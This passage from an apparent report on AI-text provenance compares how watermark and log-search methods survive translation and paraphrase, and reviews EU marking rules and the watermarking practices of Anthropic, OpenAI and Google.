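| Green list, context width 1 | 0.987 | 93.0% |
| DualGuard | 0.970 | 83.5% |
| X-SIR | 0.928 | 65.5% |
| SIR | 0.927 | 65.0% |
| SynthID-Text | 0.784 | 29.5% |
| Gumbel-max | 0.845 | 19.0% |

The plain green list did best, as it had after paraphrase in the same study. X-SIR had no real advantage over SIR, which is unsurprising because the text was translated back into its original language. SynthID-Text and the Gumbel-max watermark, both with a context width of 4, lost the most detectability. Li and colleagues didn't include the fixed green list.

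### Recovering a message after a round trip

Results look far worse in some recent round-trip tests of multi-bit watermarks. Park and colleagues hid 16-bit messages in 200-token texts by Mistral-7B and translated the texts into French and back. Their scheme, WeaveMark, recovered 36.6% of the messages, down from 99.0% in unedited text. The best of five other schemes recovered 4.0%.

These figures can't be set beside detection rates. To detect a mark, a detector can pool the evidence from every token, but to recover a message it has to get each bit right from a share of that evidence. Suppose a translated text keeps enough evidence for an average z of 4. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would find 95% of such texts. If the same evidence had to carry 16 bits, with a sixteenth of the tokens for each, the average z per bit would be 4/√16 = 1. The decoder would read each bit correctly with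 a probability of 84%, and all 16 with a probability of

0.84¹⁶ ≈ 6%.

DualGuard's result after translation into Chinese and back is consistent with WeaveMark's losses. By the conversion used earlier, an AUC of 0.970 puts marked texts about 2.65 standard deviations above human ones. If that evidence were spread over a 16-bit message, a simple decoder would recover the whole message about 1% of the time. The methods compared with WeaveMark did so between 0.4% and 4.0% of the time. The two tests also used different models, and text from OPT-1.3B can carry a stronger watermark than text from most models.

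WeaveMark does better than its rivals partly because it spreads the bits of its message more evenly across the text. Like BiMark, it splits the vocabulary in ten different ways at each position and shifts some probability towards one side of each split. BiMark uses all ten splits at a position for the same bit, so in a short text some bits get many tokens and others very few. WeaveMark divides the splits among several bits, and shuffles them each time because earlier splits leave a clearer signal than later ones.

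WeaveMark also adds an error-correcting code, which turns the 16 bits into 32 in such a way that any two valid messages differ in at least eight places. The decoder counts votes for 0 and 1 at each place and chooses the valid message c that maximises

Σ_p s_p (2c_p − 1),

where s_p is the number of votes for 1 minus the number for 0. A vote of 100 to 0 therefore counts for far more than one of 100 to 99. The value of this was clear after a light paraphrase. WeaveMark read 81% of its coded bits correctly and BiMark 84% of its message bits, yet WeaveMark recovered 59.1% of the whole messages and BiMark only 13.5%.

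Round-trip translation damaged WeaveMark's watermark more than summarizing the text to 30% of its length, after which WeaveMark still recovered 61.5% of the messages. These summaries were only about 60 tokens long. In another of the paper's tests, WeaveMark recovered 76.0% of messages from unedited 50-token texts, so the summaries probably copied many phrases word for word. Translating a text into French and back keeps all the content but fewer of the exact phrases.

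Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on their selective disclosure watermark, which lets different people read different parts of a message. A provider might want to let anyone check which company's model wrote a text, but let only an auditor learn which account requested it. The software divides the vocabulary into 20 blocks. It uses the public part of the message and one key to choose a block, then the private part and a second key to choose a token within that block. Someone with only the public key can read the private bits no better than by guessing. Averaged over keys, each token still appears with its original probability.

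They again translated the texts into French and back, using the same 24-bit messages and 200-token length as in their editing tests. The table gives bit accuracy, the share of bits read correctly.

| Scheme | Unedited | After the round trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, one level | 98.1% | 78.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, two levels | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| BiMark | 89.4% | 68.7% |
| MPAC | 88.2% | 65.0% |
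| StealthInk | 74.8% | 56.9% |

Only the two-level version offers selective disclosure, and it is less accurate because the public and private parts must share the freedom in each token choice. BiMark's drop corresponds to keeping about 39% of the signal. This is equivalent to randomly replacing about 17% of the tokens, according to the formula that fitted BiMark's losses after light editing.

The one-level scheme's 78.0% is a bit accuracy, a more lenient measure than the one used for WeaveMark's 36.6%. The scheme reads its message in eight pieces of three bits each. If errors in different pieces were independent, it would get all eight right in only about 2% of texts. Its longer message and lack of an error-correcting code both make full recovery less likely. An auditor who needs an exact account number could rarely rely on the scheme after a text has been translated into another language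 and back.

### Translations that carry the translator's mark

Anthropic states that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, because Claude chooses every word. It also warns, in documentation quoted by the United Nations University, that the watermark may not survive if someone translates the text. These statements can both be true because translation destroys the watermark of the model that wrote the original, while a translation model that watermarks its output adds its own.

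A watermark detected in a translated text is weak evidence of who wrote the original, because the mark may come from the translator. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a communications team could put an AI signature on a human-drafted press release by having Claude translate it. If one company's model writes a text and another company's model translates it, the translation will have a mark detectable only with the second company's key. If a text is translated into another language and back, the final version carries the last translator's mark, even if a person wrote the entire original.

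The strength of the new mark depends partly on the language. In *TextSeal*, a 20-billion-parameter model answered questions in five languages with a Gumbel-max watermark. Detection was strongest in Arabic and Chinese and weakest in Japanese, at 51%. *TextSeal* attributes this to the lower entropy of text in East Asian scripts, but that doesn't explain the strong detection in Chinese. Fernandez and colleagues had a Llama model rewrite Wikipedia paragraphs with a watermark, and compared outputs of 400 to 600 tokens. At equal watermark strength, the rewrites preserved less of the meaning in Spanish, French and Russian than in English. The model may have had fewer good alternatives in those languages, or the measure of meaning may have been less accurate for them.

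These experiments involved answers and rewritten paragraphs, so they are only a rough guide to translations. A translator has less freedom than someone writing an answer because the source text fixes the content, which should weaken the watermark. The watermark may also affect the translation. When Park and colleagues used WeaveMark on translations from English into Romanian, the BLEU score, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, fell from 25.2 to 23.2. BERTScore, a measure of meaning, barely changed.

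Some recent schemes described as multilingual are designed to mark text in many languages, but that doesn't by itself make the mark survive translation. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026), for example, addresses where to place a watermark in a text when languages differ in word order, word forms and script.

### Searching stored outputs across languages

Log search has an advantage because translation keeps the content it relies on. But BM25, the word search that did best on paraphrased English, would match little beyond names and numbers in a French translation of an English output, because it can't match "rain" with "pluie".

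The provider could translate the submitted text back before searching, as STEAM does before testing for a watermark. The result would be much like a paraphrase of the stored output, and BM25 retrieved paraphrases well in the experiments of Krishna and colleagues. STEAM's results show that translating back restores enough of the original wording to detect a watermark. Matching with BM25 should be easier, since it doesn't need neighbouring words to stay together. This evidence is indirect, however, because STEAM looks for a pattern in one text rather than a match among millions.

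A provider whose log contains many languages could translate each output into English when storing it, and each submitted text into English before the search. One search would then cover every language. The provider would have to pay for translating everything the model writes in other languages, and errors in either translation would lower the score.

Comparing texts by multilingual meaning vectors would avoid the need for translation. The version of SIR by He and colleagues already uses a multilingual embedding model, and the same kind of model could compare a French text directly with stored English outputs. But meaning vectors did worse than BM25 on English paraphrases, and there is no reason to expect them to do better across languages. They may also be less accurate in languages with little training data.

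A cross-language search would also flag more people for their own work. Someone who writes a report in English and has a chatbot translate it into French could be flagged for the English original, because the log contains the French version.

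## Why do providers and regulators choose watermarks over stored outputs?

In the published comparisons, searching a log of past outputs finds fully paraphrased text at least as often as a watermark does. Yet the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires AI providers that sign it to watermark most of the text their systems write, and leaves logging optional. A log conflicts with users' privacy and their right to have data deleted, whereas a provider can watermark text without keeping any of it. Outsiders also can't easily search a log. These problems matter more than the storage a log requires.

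### The size of the log

In 2023 Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing everything ChatGPT wrote would take about 5 terabytes (TB) a month, which fits on a portable hard disk. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it has 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them gets 20 replies a week, and the average reply is about 200 words or 1.2 kilobytes, a week's log comes to

1.2 billion × 20 × 1.2 kB ≈ 29 TB,

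or about 1,500 TB a year. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, a full year's log would cost around $30,000 a month to keep. The index and backups add to that. For example, a meaning index that stores 768 four-byte numbers for each reply takes up two and a half times as much space as the text. The estimate also leaves out text that other companies generate with OpenAI's models. Even several times the cost would be small for a company with more than a billion users.

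Search time is manageable too. Krishna and colleagues estimated that searching a month of ChatGPT's outputs would take 130 seconds on a laptop. A monthly log is now about 25 times as large, so the same search might take nearly an hour, but a data centre can split the work among many machines.

False matches are a larger problem. The assumed log grows by 24 billion replies a week, or 1.25 trillion a year. To keep the false positive rate at 1% over a year's log, the probability that a human-written text matches a randomly chosen reply must be at most 8 in a quadrillion. For the largest log that Krishna and colleagues tested, the limit was about 7 in 10 billion.

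If detection kept falling at the measured rate as the log grows, searching a year's log would find about 93% of paraphrased book-like texts and 40% of paraphrased Wikipedia-like ones. Searching only three weeks of replies would raise the Wikipedia-like figure to just 50%, because detection falls with the logarithm of the log's size. These figures are only illustrative, like the earlier estimate for 15 billion outputs.

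### Privacy and deletion

In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) considers privacy the hardest problem with logs. Puccetti argues that storing every output would make it impossible for users to exercise their right to be forgotten under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That goes too far, since a provider could delete a reply whenever its user asked. But each deletion would also remove the evidence that the chatbot wrote the text. A student could hide a chatbot's help with an essay by asking the provider to erase the conversation before anyone searched the logs. The provider can't delete a watermark from an essay the student has already handed in.

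Many chat services already keep conversations so that users can return to them. Log search would require the provider to keep them longer and use them to answer questions from strangers. Krishna and colleagues warned that this could expose private conversations. Someone who suspects that a coworker asked a chatbot about an illness could write a likely reply, submit it and see whether it matches anything in the log. The guess doesn't have to be exact, because a search that recognises paraphrases also accepts approximate wording. A watermark detector wouldn't reveal whether the conversation took place, because the guessed text carries no watermark.

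For images, a provider can store a short fingerprint of each output instead of the output itself. Puccetti notes that researchers have not studied this for text, because identifying features are hard to extract from a passage. The closest equivalent for text is to store only a vector of each reply's meaning, but the vector still reveals the reply's topic, and searches by meaning did worse than word searches in the 2023 experiments.

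### Who can run the check, and on which models

Puccetti rates each method on five-point scales. The table summarises the ratings for three of them.

| Property | Watermark | Log search | Passive detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance on unedited text | Very high | Very high | High |
| Resilience to editing | Resilient | Highly resilient | Resilient |
| Works across subjects and styles | Better in some | Yes | Better in some |
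| Use across providers | Needs shared algorithms and secrets | Limited | Needs shared algorithms |
| Computing cost | Limited | Moderate | Limited |
| Effect on the text | Mild, imperceptible | None | None |

These ratings are one expert's judgements, not measurements. Log search rates at least as well as watermarking on detection, editing, range of subjects and text quality, but worse on cost and use across providers. Even so, Puccetti recommends metadata and watermarks as the main methods for general chatbots, with logging as a possible supplement.

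A provider that lets outsiders search its log of outputs must either hand over its users' text or run a search service itself. With a watermark, it only needs to share the detection method and a short key. But in most schemes anyone with the key can also forge the watermark, so providers have a reason to keep the key and run the detector themselves. Someone who wants to check an essay would then have to ask every provider.

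Checking a text with many providers also raises the chance of a false positive, just as testing many keys does. If 50 providers each have a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, a human-written text has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once, so a shared checking service would need much stricter thresholds. Log searches would have the same problem, and they lack the exact tests that allow watermark detectors to reach very low false positive rates.

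A log also covers only text that passes through the provider's servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer never sees the output. A watermark added by the software that picks each token doesn't solve this problem, because the user controls that software and can turn the watermark off.

The developer can instead build a mark into the model's weights, which Puccetti calls structural marking. One method trains the model on text that is about 5% watermarked, so that it learns to write in the same pattern. Another, GaussMark, adds a little random noise to some of the weights, and a detector can later test for that noise. Such a mark remains when a user changes the sampling software, though further training can remove it. It is also weaker than an ordinary watermark and needs longer texts for detection.

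A passive detector can check text from an open model without help from its developer. Log search works better in closed settings. Puccetti expects schools to use self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can read, which avoids most of the privacy problem if students know that tutors can read them.

### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

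The Code of Practice, published on 10 June, explains how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the law. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

For plain text longer than 200 tokens, the Code requires only a watermark, because plain text can't carry metadata. For formats that can, such as PDFs and web pages, it requires both a watermark and signed metadata.

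The rules became less demanding between drafts. The first draft, released in December (European Commission, 2025), would have required logging or a similar method wherever the other marks were insufficient. The second draft (European Commission, 2026) made logging optional.

| Measure | December 2025 | March 2026 | Final, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark in text | Required | Required, except in very short text | Required above 200 tokens |
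| Logging or fingerprinting | Required where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional, and not enough alone |
| Passive detection | Required of model providers, as an alternative to logging | Optional | Optional, and not yet mature enough |
| Mark built into open weights | Required | Model-level marking encouraged | Model-level watermarking encouraged |
| Signed certificate for plain text | Required | Encouraged | Dropped |

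WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, asked for stronger open-weight requirements after the second draft. The final version has none.

Providers that keep a log must record only outputs and let users control what is stored and for how long. This protects privacy but makes the log poor evidence, because anyone who expects their text to be checked can opt out. The Code's criticism of passive detectors applies more to rewritten text than to ordinary chatbot prose, which the best commercial detectors identified almost without error in Epoch AI's test that same month.

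The Code requires providers to show "low error rates" on varied samples, including text their own system didn't write, but it sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum detection rate. Providers also have to report how accuracy changes with length and subject, and test against word substitution, inserted and deleted characters, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. Until the EU recognises common benchmarks, they can use internal ones.

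The Code also doesn't name a baseline, so a provider doesn't have to show that its watermark finds more text than log search, a passive detector or a fixed green list would. Only a provider that wants to use a different technique has to prove that the technique performs at least as well as the rules require, and that level is unclear because the rules give no figures.

The Code describes 200 tokens as long enough for "at least a basic level of reliability", but reliability at that length depends heavily on the text. If half of the tokens in the earlier 200-token example had no plausible alternative, a detector with a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would find only about one in six such texts.

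The requirement to withstand paraphrase is even harder to meet, because rewriting by ChatGPT reduced detection to below 30% for every scheme Liang and colleagues tested. Providers can probably comply anyway, because the requirement covers only what is "technically feasible". The Code also lets providers restrict access to a text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, while its results may mislead the public.

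### Claude's watermark

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026 and explained its watermark in August. It applies its version of SynthID-Text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. The company acknowledges that the mark is weaker in factual text and code, and that detection works poorly on short passages. The mark also can't be used to distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

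The watermark does not identify a user or a conversation. A log could connect a text to the account that requested it, which would help an investigator but also expose every other user to the same inquiry.

Anthropic promised a detection service in August. By early December, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it had opened a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and selected companies that must check their own Claude output. It had also extended the watermark to many older models, though on six of them it may be unreliable under some developer settings.

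Neither document gives a detection rate or false positive rate for any length of text, and there seem to be no independent measurements of Claude's watermark. The published results for SynthID-Text come from other models, whose entropy and settings may differ from Claude's. Researchers with access to the preview could now measure these rates for Claude.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had a working text watermark years before the Code but did not release it. In August 2024 the company said the method was highly accurate and withstood local changes, including some paraphrasing, but was much less robust when someone translated the text or had another model reword it. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language.

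Two years later, Axios reported that OpenAI's marking still focused on images and audio. *Claude AI Watermark* (Lawson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the Code's signatories. The Code has separate sections for companies that provide AI systems and those that use them, and a company can sign either. If OpenAI signed the providers' section, it has to watermark ChatGPT's longer texts, but it is unclear whether the company now does so.

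Google marks Gemini's text output and has also released SynthID-Text for others to use. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains that models with the same tokenizer can share one watermark and one detector if the detector is trained on text from each model. Sharing would require fewer separate checks, but a positive result would no longer show which model wrote the text.

### Quality, edited human writing and rewriting

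Lawson describes users' reactions to Claude's watermark as split. One worry is that it makes the writing worse. Anthropic replies that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures. It also cites Google DeepMind's live test on Gemini, and a controlled study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. These tests make a large loss of quality unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one, or one confined to a few kinds of writing.

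The losses that researchers measured for the green list don't apply to this design, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over keys. But a provider uses one key for a long time, so the watermark can make separate answers more alike. If two words are equally likely after the same four tokens, two answers would agree on the word half the time without a watermark, but more than nine times in ten with 30 rounds of SynthID-Text's tournament. Someone reading a single answer wouldn't notice, but someone who asks for ten versions of a slogan might.

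Axios also raises a second objection, about people who have a model clean up their own writing. Anthropic replies that light proofreading may leave too little of the watermark to detect.

With a green-list watermark, heavy editing by a model can make a person's work look machine-written, even though most of the words are still the person's. Suppose a person writes 1,000 tokens, and 45% of the tokens a model chooses are green, compared with 25% by chance. If the model changes 50 tokens, the text gains 10 green ones on average and has a z-score of about 0.7, far too low to flag. If it changes 300, the average z-score is about 4.4, and a detector would probably flag the text.

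Log search and passive detectors can be much harsher on such writers, as the student's improved essay and the lightly edited abstracts showed. The AI Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, but Puccetti points out that it doesn't define assistance. Better statistics would do less to address OpenAI's concern about stigma, because the watermark would correctly show that the writer had used AI.

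The third objection is that rewriting removes the mark too easily. Anthropic accepts that replacing every word will remove it, and suggests that the result may no longer count as AI-generated. That is reasonable when a person does the rewriting, but when another model does it, the text is still machine-written and may carry no mark, for instance if that model runs on a private computer. A log search would be more likely to identify such a text, as long as the original was still in the log.
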